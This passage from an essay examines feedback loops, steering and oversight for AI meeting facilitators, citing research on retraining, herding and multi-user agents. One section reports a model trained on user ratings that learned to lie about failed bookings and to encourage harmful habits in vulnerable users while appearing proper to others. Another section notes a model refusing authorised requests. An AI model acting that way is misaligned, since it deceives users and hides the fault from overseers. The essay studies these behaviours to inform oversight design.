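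If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. An extreme example from Perdomo and colleagues can be adapted to a hiring panel. Suppose the panel resents being predictable, so it rejects a candidate when the system scores her chances at one half or more and appoints her when the score is lower. A model retrained on each outcome will alternate between scores of 0 and 1 forever.

### Why a stable model can still be a bad one

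Another of their examples, a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, shows one way such a loop can settle. In a hiring version with invented numbers, an assistant forecasts whether a panel will appoint each candidate, and the panel sees the forecast. Without a forecast, panels appoint 60% of candidates with long publication lists and 40% of the others. For every ten percentage points a forecast is above or below 50%, the appointment rate rises or falls by three points.

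The first model, trained on unassisted panels, forecasts a 60% appointment rate for candidates with long lists. Panels that see this forecast appoint 63% of them. The developers retrain the model, its forecast becomes 63%, and the appointment rate rises to 63.9%. With further retraining, the rate settles at 64.3%.

| Model | Forecast for a long list | Share appointed | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
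| First | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Performatively optimal | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The stable model's forecasts come true exactly, so an accuracy check would show no problem. But the forecasts have widened the gap between the two kinds of candidate from 20 points to almost 29. The loss measures only whether the model predicted the panel's choice, so nobody has checked whether people with long publication lists make better colleagues.

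Choosing the performatively optimal model doesn't fix this. That model overstates the chances of candidates with long lists, and its error is the lowest of the three because its influence makes the panel more predictable. A developer who minimised performative risk would therefore favour a model that steers the panel.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that a model's stable points lie close to its optimum when the model has little influence and the loss meets certain conditions. Otherwise, they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives one example in which the stable point can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum, and another in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk. The fact that retraining has settled is therefore weak evidence that the model is good, even as measured by the loss it was trained to minimize.

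### When the system has a lot of influence

A facilitator or forecaster that everyone in the room reads may have far more influence than the original theory allows. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more hopeful analysis of this case. He assumes that outcomes depend partly on the model's last prediction and partly on a "stable signal" that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. In the simplest version,

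next prediction = (s + b × last prediction) / (1 + δ)

where *s* is the stable signal, *b* is the strength of the model's influence, and δ is a penalty that the developers impose on large predictions. Without the penalty, retraining settles only if *b* is between −1 and 1. With it, retraining settles whenever the size of *b* is less than 1 + δ, so developers can always choose a penalty large enough. The predictions end up proportional to *s*, which means that they rank the options correctly even if the numbers themselves are off.

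In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90% on how prominently a platform displays an item and 10% on its quality. Repeated retraining still leads the system to rank items by quality, though this may be slow. If the developers rescale the predictions after each round, his bound on the remaining misalignment shrinks by a tenth per round, so it takes 22 rounds to fall by 90%, or five and a half years with quarterly retraining.

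For group decisions, the stable signal may not be worth finding, because it includes everything that would affect the decision without the system. If junior members defer to senior ones whether or not an AI is present, that deference is part of the signal, and retraining will preserve it.

The ranking can also go wrong when the system influences some cases more than others. Suppose a junior's proposal has a stable signal of 2 and a senior's has 1, but people act more readily on a prediction that favours the senior, so *b* is 0.2 for the junior and 0.8 for the senior. By Hardt's formula, each prediction settles at s/(1 + δ − b):

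| | Junior's proposal | Senior's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty (δ = 0) | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Penalty (δ = 1) | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Without the penalty, the senior's proposal ranks first despite having half the independent support. The penalty corrects the ranking in this case. Developers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data, but they can also limit a feedback loop.

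Fresh data helps too. Hardt considers language models repeatedly trained on a mixture of real text and text from the previous model. If a tenth of each new training set is real, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, and the error halves in about seven rounds. If developers instead keep all the old data and add new batches that are a tenth real, the error falls much more slowly, and halving it eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

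A control arm of groups that meet without the system could supply training data that the system has not shaped. For a system that learns from meetings, this is the nearest equivalent to real text. The groups must not have used the system recently, since people may carry habits they picked up from it into their next meeting. Hardt derived these results mathematically for idealised models and did not test them on people.

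### What experiments have found

The best evidence that small early differences can decide a collective outcome comes from experiments without AI. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports on two experiments in which 14,341 people visited a website offering 48 unknown songs. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others were assigned to separate "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Each experiment had eight worlds, and every song started with zero downloads in each world.

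In every world that showed download counts, popular songs took a larger share of the downloads than they did when people chose independently. The same song could also succeed in one world and fail in another. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. In the first experiment, the site displayed songs in a random grid. In the second, it listed them in order of downloads, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. An ordered list works much like a summary that opens with the most discussed option, so this comparison is the closest real counterpart to raising *k* in the model.

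Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted the experiment for 13 language models, with 12,960 agents running on each. The agents chose four songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Seeing earlier agents' recommendations changed their choices much more than seeing download counts had changed people's. The average shift from independent choices was about nine times the human one when titles were in random order and four times when the most recommended came first. Models designed to reason before answering were influenced less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the most recommended titles came first. The comparison with people is rough, because people in the original experiment listened to different songs and chose how many to try.

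*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) gives evidence that people absorb an AI's bias. Participants briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. New participants then judged each set, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. The answers they gave before seeing the network's drifted from 51% "more sad" in the first block to 61% in the last. There was no significant drift when participants saw other people's answers instead.

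The researchers traced the network's exaggeration to noise in the labels. The network reproduced a 3% bias when the labels were otherwise accurate, but answered "more sad" every time when the labels were random with the same bias. This makes sense for a system trained to be right as often as possible. If 53% of the labels are "sad" and nothing else about them is predictable, always answering "sad" is right 53% of the time, while answering "sad" at random in 53% of cases is right only about 50% of the time. Group decisions are also noisy. If a panel's choices looked random except for a slight tendency to pick the candidate someone mentioned first, a system trained to predict them might learn to back that candidate every time.

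Glickman and Sharot tested a chain from people to a machine to other people. They did not retrain the network on the new participants' answers, so the claim that the bias would keep growing is an inference. In another of their experiments, people estimated the movement of dots alongside an algorithm whose estimates were 25 points too high on average. Over five blocks, people's own estimates were biased in the same direction by about 5 points on average, and this bias grew the longer they worked with the algorithm. People's own judgement improved when the algorithm was accurate, so the same kind of loop can also spread accuracy.

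Later work also suggests a feedback loop but doesn't demonstrate the whole loop either. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased model copied its racial preferences almost exactly. It argues that such decisions then enter the text and feedback that developers use to train the next model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It found that drops in the diversity of concepts coincided with releases of new model versions, and treats this as partial support. However, a new version may also bring in different users or uses, so the timing alone is weak evidence of a loop.

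### Learning from users' approval

A developer might try to avoid these problems by training a facilitator on what users say they like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this approach with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had a fairly small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to the users, collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, retrained the model on them, and repeated the process.

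In one setting, the model had to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model reported the error. Over repeated rounds, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. In a setting that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded it for doing so, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way. The model identified these users from cues in their background information and behaved properly with everyone else, so a check on typical users would probably have missed the problem. Williams and colleagues also used other LLMs to filter bad conversations out of the training data, which helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

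Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, but real people do seem to reward flattery. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that excessively agreeable answers made people trust and prefer a chatbot more and made them less willing to repair conflicts with others.

In a group, the same kind of training could favour the majority. If three of four members give a facilitator a high rating for treating their preference as settled, and the fourth gives it a low one, the average rating is still good. A facilitator trained on such ratings might learn to recognise groups with one dissenter and play down the disagreement. This extrapolates from conversations with one simulated user at a time, and no experiment has tested it with a live group.

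### Which results involve live groups

| Evidence | Who took part | What it tested | Did people discuss a decision together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salganik and colleagues | 14,341 people | A complete loop through download counts, with no AI | No |
| Glickman and Sharot | 1,401 people, individually | Bias passing from people to an AI and on to other people | No |
| *The Lock-in Hypothesis* | Chatbot users and simulations | Diversity of concepts over time | No |
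| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Repeated retraining on ratings | No |
| Hashemi and colleagues | LLM agents | A complete loop through recommendation counts | No |

None of this research measured whether an AI system's errors grow while people are discussing a decision. Some of the experiments with live groups come closer. In the tangram game, people and agents adapted to one another, but they had no decision to make. DreamTeam ran a complete feedback loop with real teams, because the rules it had already chosen affected the scores it used to choose new ones, but it optimized for the real goal rather than a proxy.

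Live tests of facilitators that learn across events have begun. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) compared a facilitator using a learned prompt with an expert facilitator. How heard people felt and how well groups performed did not differ significantly between the two, and the learned version used about a quarter fewer turns. The researchers did not assign groups to facilitators at random, so these results are only suggestive. Members of the same group also gave more similar ratings of safety and inclusion with the learned facilitator. That may be a real benefit, but this comparison can't show what would happen if the next version learned from groups that this one had shaped.

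### Do people notice and correct such loops?

People in the group can counteract a feedback loop. If a summary gives too much space to a bad idea, someone may object, and the group may trust the next summary less. The music experiment offers good evidence of such correction. Hashemi and colleagues applied a method that van de Rijt had developed for the original human data. They tested whether the first or second half of each world's downloads better matched the choices of people who had seen no download counts. The second half matched better in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 when songs appeared in a random grid, and from 0.58 to 0.66 when they appeared in an ordered list.

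*Self-correcting dynamics in social influence processes* (2019) reports a new, longer experiment in which the better option eventually became the more popular one in every trial. It explains that this can happen because some people resist the majority and choose what they think is best, which gives later people a reason to do the same, until the better option takes the lead. *The marginal majority effect* (2024) adds that a group gets stuck on the worse option when the pull of a slight majority is stronger than the difference in quality, and otherwise corrects itself.

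The model of a meeting can include this. Suppose that at each step a fraction *m* of the discussion reflects people's independent judgement, which would give A only 30% of the support:

next x = (1 − c − m)x + cg + 0.3m

With *k* = 2 and *c* = 0.2, so that people follow the facilitator less than before, the outcome depends on *m* and on the size of A's initial lead:

| Independent judgement (*m*) | A's initial share | What happens |
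|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.55 | A loses its lead after four steps |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | A loses its lead after ten steps |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | A's share rises to 0.83 and stays there |

So the objection is right in many cases, but correction takes time. The worlds in the music experiment averaged about 800 visitors, and the improvement appeared in the second half of their downloads, whereas a hiring panel makes only one decision. In the city task, the LLM posted about seven messages in ten minutes, so a discussion that needed ten summaries to correct itself would end before it could.

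Correction also requires people who can recognise the better option for themselves. Anyone could listen to a song and decide whether it was good, but in a hidden profile, independent judgement moves the group further towards the wrong option until someone shares the missing facts. Ana, Ben and Carla would therefore see no reason to object to a summary that favoured office B.

People also do not reliably notice that a system has influenced them. When asked, participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with dots said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured effects were equally large. In the experiment with faces, knowing that advice came from an AI did not protect people either. Their answers reached 61% "more sad" in the last block when they knew the network was an AI, compared with 55% when the researchers passed it off as another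 person. People may have trusted the AI because they expected it to be better at the task, which is often a sensible assumption.

AI members could weaken correction further, because they may not resist a majority as people do. In Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, when the most recommended songs came first, the agents' later recommendations were on average no closer than their earlier ones to the choices they made independently. More capable models were less easily swayed, so newer ones may do better, but even the more capable models did not always correct themselves. A group with several AI members might have fewer participants willing to go against an early favourite, but this too is an extrapolation, because each population in the experiment contained only copies of one model.

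People in a meeting are best able to correct errors they can see. Swan could have pointed out that the facilitator had recorded the wrong charity shares, and Dina could have restored her offer of fewer evening buses if someone had shown her the relayed message. The effects of loops across events are much harder for them to see. A panel shown a forecast of 64% cannot tell from the figure that it would have been 60% without earlier forecasts. Finding that out requires comparing records from many groups that used the system with records from groups that decided without it, and only the system's operator is likely to have these.

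## Oversight when the people in the room are being influenced

The obvious people to oversee a facilitator are the people using it. They can read its messages, and the decision is theirs. The argument against relying on them alone goes like this:

1. Overseeing a system requires a judge whose judgement the system has not shaped.
2. A system that takes part in a discussion shapes how the participants judge that discussion, including its own part in it.
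3. Therefore the participants alone cannot oversee it.

The conclusion is mostly right, but the premises need some changes. Premise 1 is too demanding. If a facilitator gets Carla to say that office A is ready to move into, it has influenced everyone's judgement, but they can judge better as a result. An overseer needs evidence that would look different if the system were at fault, and satisfaction ratings do not provide it. In the charity experiment, Parisi and colleagues found that people's satisfaction with the outcome averaged 4.5 out of 5 with either facilitator and without one, although groups with a facilitator gave the women's fund up to 5.5 percentage points less.

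Premise 2 has some support. People working with a biased algorithm underestimated its influence on them, and members of the hiring groups could not tell how well their group had done. Parisi and colleagues also claim, on thin evidence, that facilitation raised trust in the process. If it did, the system would be making the people who judge it more favorable to it.

Even participants who judged the facilitator with complete detachment could miss the shift, because each group saw only its own decision. Participants can oversee what they can check themselves, such as whether the facilitator recorded Swan's figures correctly, but they need evidence from outside the room to detect a systematic tilt.

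### Objections to looking outside the room

People keep most of their own judgement when a facilitator influences them, so a group should notice gross errors, but it may miss smaller ones. Everyone in a meeting reads the same messages, so the facilitator's influence pushes them all the same way and does not average out. Suppose each member's judgement is off by about 10 points at random, and the system pushes everyone 5 points in one direction. Averaging five members reduces the random error to about 4.5 points, and averaging fifty reduces it to 1.4, but the push remains 5 points.

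Human facilitators influence groups too, and a chair with a favourite candidate may do so deliberately, so it seems unfair to require software to have no influence at all. The charity experiment had no human facilitator, so we can't tell from it whether a person would have moved more money or less. Still, a single AI system may run thousands of meetings with the same bias, while the biases of thousands of human facilitators will partly cancel out. Software is also much easier to check, since an operator can log everything it does and test it against a control arm. It therefore seems to me that AI facilitators should be compared with human ones but still be checked.

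The strongest objection to outside oversight is that participants have the best claim to decide. If residents are content with how a hearing went, an outside expert who overrules them is steering the decision herself. But an outsider can supply evidence without taking over the decision. An auditor might tell a council that its facilitator shifts money from parks to roads. If the council replies that it is happy with the result, it is knowingly accepting that influence.

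### Whom the system serves

Outside evidence can show how a system affects decisions, but someone still has to say what it should do. A system's principals are the people whose goals or instructions it is supposed to act on. An AI facilitator at a hearing may have dozens of principals, and they may want different things. The organiser might want the meeting to finish by nine, while the chair wants the cheaper bus route and the members disagree with one another.

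Most assistants were designed to serve one user, not a group. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such assistants being used in ways that involved other people. One problem it describes is an assistant treating a third party's words as its user's own. The format in which LLMs receive conversations makes this mistake more likely, because it normally has a single "user" role, and software has to write each person's name into the text. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that a model's habit of helping whoever is talking to it is wrong when it is acting for someone else. In a meeting, this habit would favour the member who addressed the AI facilitator most often.

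Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the choice mathematically. The system picks the action with the highest weighted sum of everyone's benefit, within limits on whose instructions it may override and what it may disclose. Suppose a facilitator must either end a discussion or ask Carla for her view, with these invented benefits:

| Action | Chair | Ana | Ben | Carla | Total if all count equally | Total if the chair counts three times |
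|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the discussion | 9 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 21 | 39 |
| Ask Carla | 4 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 25 | 33 |

The answer changes once the chair counts for more than 1.8 times as much as another member. The mathematics does not determine the chair's weight, and Yang and colleagues treat it as something people outside the system must set. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) likewise calls deciding whose interests take precedence a governance choice that is not purely technical.

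Telling the system to "serve the group" does not settle the matter either. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example from social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. In it, 23 voters rank three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
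| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

- Under instant runoff, C drops out with the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- Under ranked pairs, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The method drops the narrowest of these majorities, A over B, and B wins.
- Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20.

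Each option wins under one reasonable rule. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this difficulty is general. With three or more options, any method that always produces a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and compares two options only by how people rank those two must make one person a dictator. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) concludes from this that alignment involves finding fair principles for including people with different values. For a facilitator, this means someone should choose the rule before anyone knows which option it favours.

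### Conflicting instructions and confidential facts

When all the agents in a system answer to one person, that person can settle any conflict between them. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that answer to different people, points out that no one has that authority when there are several independent principals. They have to agree, apply a policy they chose in advance, or go to an arbiter they all accept. A live meeting leaves little time to find an arbiter, so the participants mostly need a policy set beforehand.

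A sensible policy would divide authority over the system by subject. The organiser could set the time limit and the chair could set the order of topics, but nobody could instruct the system to favour an option. Members should also be able to read every instruction the system has received. Otherwise an organiser could ask it to "keep the discussion realistic" about costs, and members would mistake the result for a neutral summary.

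Current models follow such policies imperfectly. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models in simulated workplaces. In one task, each model received requests from several users with different levels of authority and had to carry out those that its instructions said should prevail. In another, it guarded restricted information, such as salaries, while answering the people who were entitled to see it. Three of the newer models scored as follows, out of 100:

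| Model | Carrying out requests that agree | Carrying out requests that conflict | Protecting restricted information | Answering authorised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2 | 86.8 | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4 | 82.0 | 97.0 | 72.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol kept nearly every secret, partly by refusing people it should have helped. Privacy also weakened as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a short test before a meeting could make a system look safer than it is. The users were simulated and the scenarios artificial, but human raters found a sample of them plausible.

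Obeying authority, which this test rewards, would be a fault in many group decisions. The test counted a model as correct when it followed a chief executive over an engineer, but at a hearing the chair's view of the bus route should count no more than Dina's. Yang and colleagues warn that their hierarchy is part of the test, not a recommendation. They want authority to come from explicit policies that people can audit and contest, because a system that follows seniority could reinforce inequalities of power.

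Confidential facts are particularly awkward for a facilitator, because its job is to get people to share what they know. Suppose Carla tells it privately that candidate B plans to leave within a year. If it asks the panel whether anyone knows about B's long-term plans, it has not revealed the fact, but everyone will suspect something. If it says nothing, the panel may appoint B without knowing. It is probably fairest to ask Carla whether she will raise the matter herself, and to use private messages in the group only with the sender's permission. Yang and colleagues recommend enforcing such limits with checks outside the model, although the written policies and request filters they tested had mixed effects.

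Private messages from the facilitator create the opposite problem. Some members of the hiring groups disliked getting messages that differed from their colleagues', and such messages also make oversight harder. A system could stress candidate A's strengths to Ana and candidate B's to Ben, and neither could tell from the shared chat. Showing everyone the facilitator's private messages after the vote would reveal such differences, but the group would have to agree to this beforehand, and the software would have to remove anything a member had said in confidence.

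### Members who game the system

When a system adapts to what people say, they have a reason to misreport their views. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate an option from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and expects the other two to give it a 6. If she rates it honestly, the average will be 5, but if she reports 0, it will fall to 4, which is closer to her own view. If the system used the median instead, the result would be 6 either way.

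The facilitator that averaged the members' charity allocations was vulnerable to this. If Butterfly had asked for 100% for Sudan instead of the 70% she wanted, the average for Sudan would have risen by ten points. The median would not have moved, because she already wanted more for Sudan than either of the other two members did.

However, medians do not solve the problem for a whole budget. Suppose three people each want 70% for a different charity and 15% for each of the other two. The median for every charity is 15%, so the medians add up to only 45% of the money. If the system scales the shares up to 100%, people can again gain by exaggerating. Conitzer and colleagues note that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards people for misreporting what they want, so a designer can only choose which kinds of gaming to make difficult.

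The way a facilitator lists the options can also change the result. Suppose 26 members of a club want to repair its hall and 24 want to sell it. If the facilitator lists two slightly different repair plans, each might get 13 votes and selling would win with 24. Conitzer and colleagues call such near-duplicates clones and recommend voting rules whose outcome does not depend on whether clones are listed. A member who wants to sell could therefore propose a second repair plan to split the repair vote. In a large online consultation, one person could also take part through several accounts, which is hardly possible in a committee room.

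Making people act on their preferences helps in some cases. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) studies a setting in which people first choose for themselves and a robot then tries to maximise everyone's total benefit. To mislead the robot, a person has to make worse choices in the first stage. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch et al., 2020) shows that it is straightforward to infer people's preferences from their actions if they earn a large enough share of the rewards themselves. The charity groups could have used a version of this, with members spending part of the budget individually before the system proposed how to divide the rest. A panel appointing one person could not do this because it has nothing to divide.

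### Who may stop it

Members need a way to stop a facilitator that is doing harm, and the choice of who can use it involves a trade-off. Suppose a committee has five members, including the chair. When the system is at fault, each member has a 20% chance of noticing and wanting to stop it. When it is working properly, each has a 3% chance of wanting to stop it anyway. If they decide independently, the results are:

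| Who can stop the system | Stops it when it is at fault | Stops it needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Any member | 67% | 14% |
| The chair | 20% | 3% |
| A majority | 6% | Under 0.1% |

These numbers are invented. Members who read the same messages will not notice problems independently, so the advantage of letting anyone stop the facilitator is smaller than in the table. But leaving that decision to the majority or the chair is a poor safeguard against a facilitator that favours whoever decides.

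Pausing the system unnecessarily usually does little damage, because the group can carry on talking. I think the best rule is to let any member pause it and to require a majority to bring it back. The pause should be anonymous, since a junior member may not want to be seen switching off something the chair likes. People could still misuse it, for example by pausing the system just before it questions their favourite option, so the log should record when each pause happened and what the system was about to post.

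A group can safely let anyone pause its AI facilitator, but it needs stricter rules for changing the system's instructions, because anyone who could rewrite the system's goals could make it serve them instead of the group. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which accepts correction from people with legitimate authority over it, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions, including malicious ones.

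### What each control catches and costs

Stopping the system is useful only if someone has noticed a problem. Other controls try to prevent problems or make them visible:

| Control | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each message | Insults, leaks, obvious mistakes | A tilt spread over many acceptable messages | Delay, and a person's full attention |
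| A veto window, after which the message goes out | The same, if the person is alert | Anything she does not read in time | A shorter delay |
| An outside observer who reads the original discussion | Missing views, one-sided summaries | Small effects on the decision | A skilled person at each event |
| Limits on how far behaviour may change | Sudden or growing changes | Faults present from the start | Slower adaptation |
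| A frozen version to return to | Faults that adaptation introduced | Faults in the frozen version | Storage, testing and lost improvements |
| Full logs | Misquotation, unequal treatment, secret instructions | Anything nobody looks for | Privacy, and time to read them |
| A decision record | Conclusions whose support has gone | Assumptions nobody wrote down | Effort during the meeting |

Approval before each message sounds safest, but a live chat leaves little time for it. One of the facilitators that Parisi and colleagues tested spoke a little less than once a minute, while the three people together wrote a message about every 21 seconds. If those messages arrived at random, the chance that nobody would write while an approver was deciding would be:

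| Time to approve | Chance that nobody writes |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 79% |
| 10 seconds | 63% |
| 20 seconds | 39% |
| 30 seconds | 25% |

Córdova and colleagues designed the facilitator in the hiring experiment to discard a draft message if anyone wrote before it was sent. If a person had to approve each message and took 20 seconds to do it, most messages would be discarded. Without the discard rule, more would get through, but some would ask people for things they had just said. An approver would also cost about as much as a human facilitator.

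An approver also judges each message separately. In the discussion about animal charities, a reasonable approver would have approved all of Gemini's summaries, because each reported what people had said. Any influence the summaries had came from repetition. Approval suits messages that could do serious damage by themselves, such as one that draws on a confidential fact, and the software could hold only those for approval.

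A veto window makes the delay predictable, but silence counts as consent, so an overseer watching several meetings would let through whatever appeared while she was looking elsewhere. If the window opens only after the message is posted, members have already read it.

An outside observer should read the original discussion before the facilitator's summary, because otherwise the system shapes her judgement too. She can see whether the summary left out the night workers, but probably not whether a better summary would have changed the group's decision.

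Limits on change have to be measured from a fixed starting point. Suppose a facilitator speaks when its score exceeds 70, and a rule lets that threshold move by two points per meeting. After ten meetings, the threshold could be 50 or 90 without breaking the rule. Keeping it between 65 and 75 would prevent this. A frozen version of the system can serve as the starting point. It should include the stored notes as well as the model and prompts, because restoring an old model but keeping a new note about Carla would bring back only part of the old behaviour.

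Logs don't protect the group during the meeting, but most of the other checks depend on them. A useful log contains the conversation, the prompts, the model version, any private messages, and the drafts that the system discarded. The discarded drafts matter because a facilitator may treat people unequally through the messages it doesn't send. If it scored Ben's silences above its threshold for inviting someone to speak and Carla's just below, a reviewer could not tell from the posted messages alone why it kept inviting Ben rather than Carla.

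### Recording what a decision rests on

A decision record keeps the reasons for a choice so that people can check and reconsider them. *BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026) describes one for a person working with several AI specialists, and a human group could use the same structure. The record is a graph that links items such as evidence, assumptions, objections and decisions, and each link shows whether one item requires, supports or contradicts another.

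In the office decision, the group chose A because it had three strengths, one each from Ana, Ben and Carla, against two for B. Suppose Ben later learns that the landlord of office A is unreliable and withdraws the strength he supplied. The count is then two against two, and the record marks the decision as no longer supported. A transcript would contain everything the group said, but it wouldn't prompt anyone to reconsider the decision.

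A conclusion can also have several independent sets of reasons. The system marks the conclusion as weakened if one set fails and as out of date if they all fail. In the paper's example, a company plans a product launch on a budget of 100 million, then cuts it to 40 million. The cut undermines the plan for paid advertising but not the case for regional partnerships, which never depended on the larger budget. An objection marks a conclusion as contested but doesn't delete it, and a majority vote cannot remove the objection. The final document includes a minority report and the conditions under which the group should reopen the decision.

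Two of the rules apply directly to steering. The first is that repeating a model's claim does not make it evidence, which would help when a facilitator keeps restating one proposal. The second is that when a person overrides the recommendation, the record includes both the stated basis and the remaining objections. I would also record who first raised each item and how often the facilitator repeated it. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) works through a similar record for three colleagues choosing software, where one has the authority to decide and the others' dissent stays on record.

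The tests so far are entirely synthetic. Manivannan generated 600 graphs and changed one or two items in each. With every link present, the software found exactly the conclusions that the change affected, while inspecting 15% of the items. When 10% of the links were deleted at random, it found about 91% of the affected conclusions and got the complete set right in only 60% of cases. In a separate trial of twelve invented business decisions, the system correctly identified what needed revision each time but declined to give a new recommendation in six, because it had not passed on enough of the surrounding constraints.

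Missing links would probably be the main problem in a real meeting, because people rarely say everything their opinions depend on. If the facilitator writes the record, it can also introduce the same errors it makes in its summaries. Members should therefore confirm the main entries before they vote. That takes time, so I would use this for decisions that are hard to reverse and skip it for a weekly planning meeting.

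### Checking for steering over many events

None of these controls would reliably reveal a shift of a few points in what groups decide. That takes a comparison of many groups with and without the system. For an outcome measured on a scale, such as a share of a budget, the standard formula for the number of groups per arm is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Here δ is the shift to detect and σ is the standard deviation of group decisions, a measure of how much they vary anyway. As before, 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. If σ is 15 points, detecting a shift of 5.5 points takes 2 × 2.8² × 15²/5.5² = 116.6, or 117 groups in each arm. A team that met every week would need four and a half years to hold the 234 meetings required for both arms.

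The value of 15 is an assumption, and an operator should replace it with a figure from its own records. The answer is sensitive to this and to other choices:

| What the operator wants to detect | Groups per arm |
|---|---|
| 5.5-point shift, σ = 15 | 117 |
| 5.5-point shift, σ = 10 | 52 |
| 5.5-point shift, σ = 20 | 208 |
| 2-point shift, σ = 15 | 882 |
| 5.5-point shift in any of nine options, σ = 15 | 195 |
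| 5.5-point shift, σ = 15, adjusting for members' private positions beforehand | 60 |

The row for nine options uses a stricter significance level to allow for the nine comparisons. The last row assumes a correlation of 0.7 between the average of members' positions before the discussion and the group's decision. Recording those positions takes each member a minute and nearly halves the number of groups needed, which is the largest reduction for the effort in the table.

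In the charity experiment, each group dealt with each charity once, so about 75 groups per condition divided money that could go to the women's fund. If the standard deviation is 15 points, an experiment of this size has a 61% chance of detecting a 5.5-point shift. Such experiments tend to overestimate the effects they detect, so the true shift may well be smaller, and a follow-up should include more than 117 groups per condition.

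A workable check for a company or council with many teams could run as follows:

1. Before collecting data, choose the outcomes. Meetings deal with different questions, so these have to be comparable across them, such as the share of money that goes to existing projects or how often the group adopts the chair's first proposal.
2. Ask members for their private positions before the system's first message.
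3. Assign whole teams at random to the current system, the frozen version or no system, and keep each team in its arm so that habits do not carry over.
4. Compare groups, not individuals, and allow for the similarity between meetings of the same team. With ten meetings per team and a correlation of 0.1 between them, each arm needs 222 meetings instead of 117.
5. Decide in advance when to look at the results. Testing at the 5% level on ten occasions as the data come in raises the chance of a false alarm to about 19%.
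6. Give the analysis to someone who does not sell or manage the system, and agree beforehand on how large a shift would lead to its withdrawal.

Comparing the adaptive system with no system measures its total effect, and comparing it with the frozen version measures how much of that effect came from adaptation. Yes-or-no outcomes need more data. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of groups that adopt the chair's proposal takes 387 groups per arm, before adjusting for similarity between meetings.

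A shift is not necessarily harmful, so the operator should report its direction and size to the people responsible for the decisions, who can judge whether they want it. Parisi and colleagues similarly call for auditing outcomes instead of relying on user satisfaction.

### When there is only one event

A council holding a single hearing cannot do any of this. Even if it used the facilitator in only six of its twelve online rooms, it could reliably detect only shifts of about 24 points or more, on the same assumptions. It therefore has to rely on testing the system beforehand and limiting what the system can do.

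One easy test is to give the facilitator pairs of invented transcripts that are identical except that the names of the two options are swapped. If it asks harder questions about cutting the last bus than about keeping it when the arguments are the same, it is biased. This test can reveal bias in the facilitator's messages, but not how people would respond to them.

At the hearing, residents can write down their positions before the facilitator says anything and again at the end. If many have moved in the same direction, the chair can ask them why. A new fact about the cost of the route would be a good answer, and the group could check it. If nobody can give a reason, the council should discuss the question further without the system before voting. An observer can compare the facilitator's summaries with the original messages. The final record can state what would justify reopening the decision.

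The council should also use a fixed version of the system that keeps nothing from earlier events and does not change its own rules during the hearing, so that residents get the version the council tested.

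## What the law requires of systems that adapt after release

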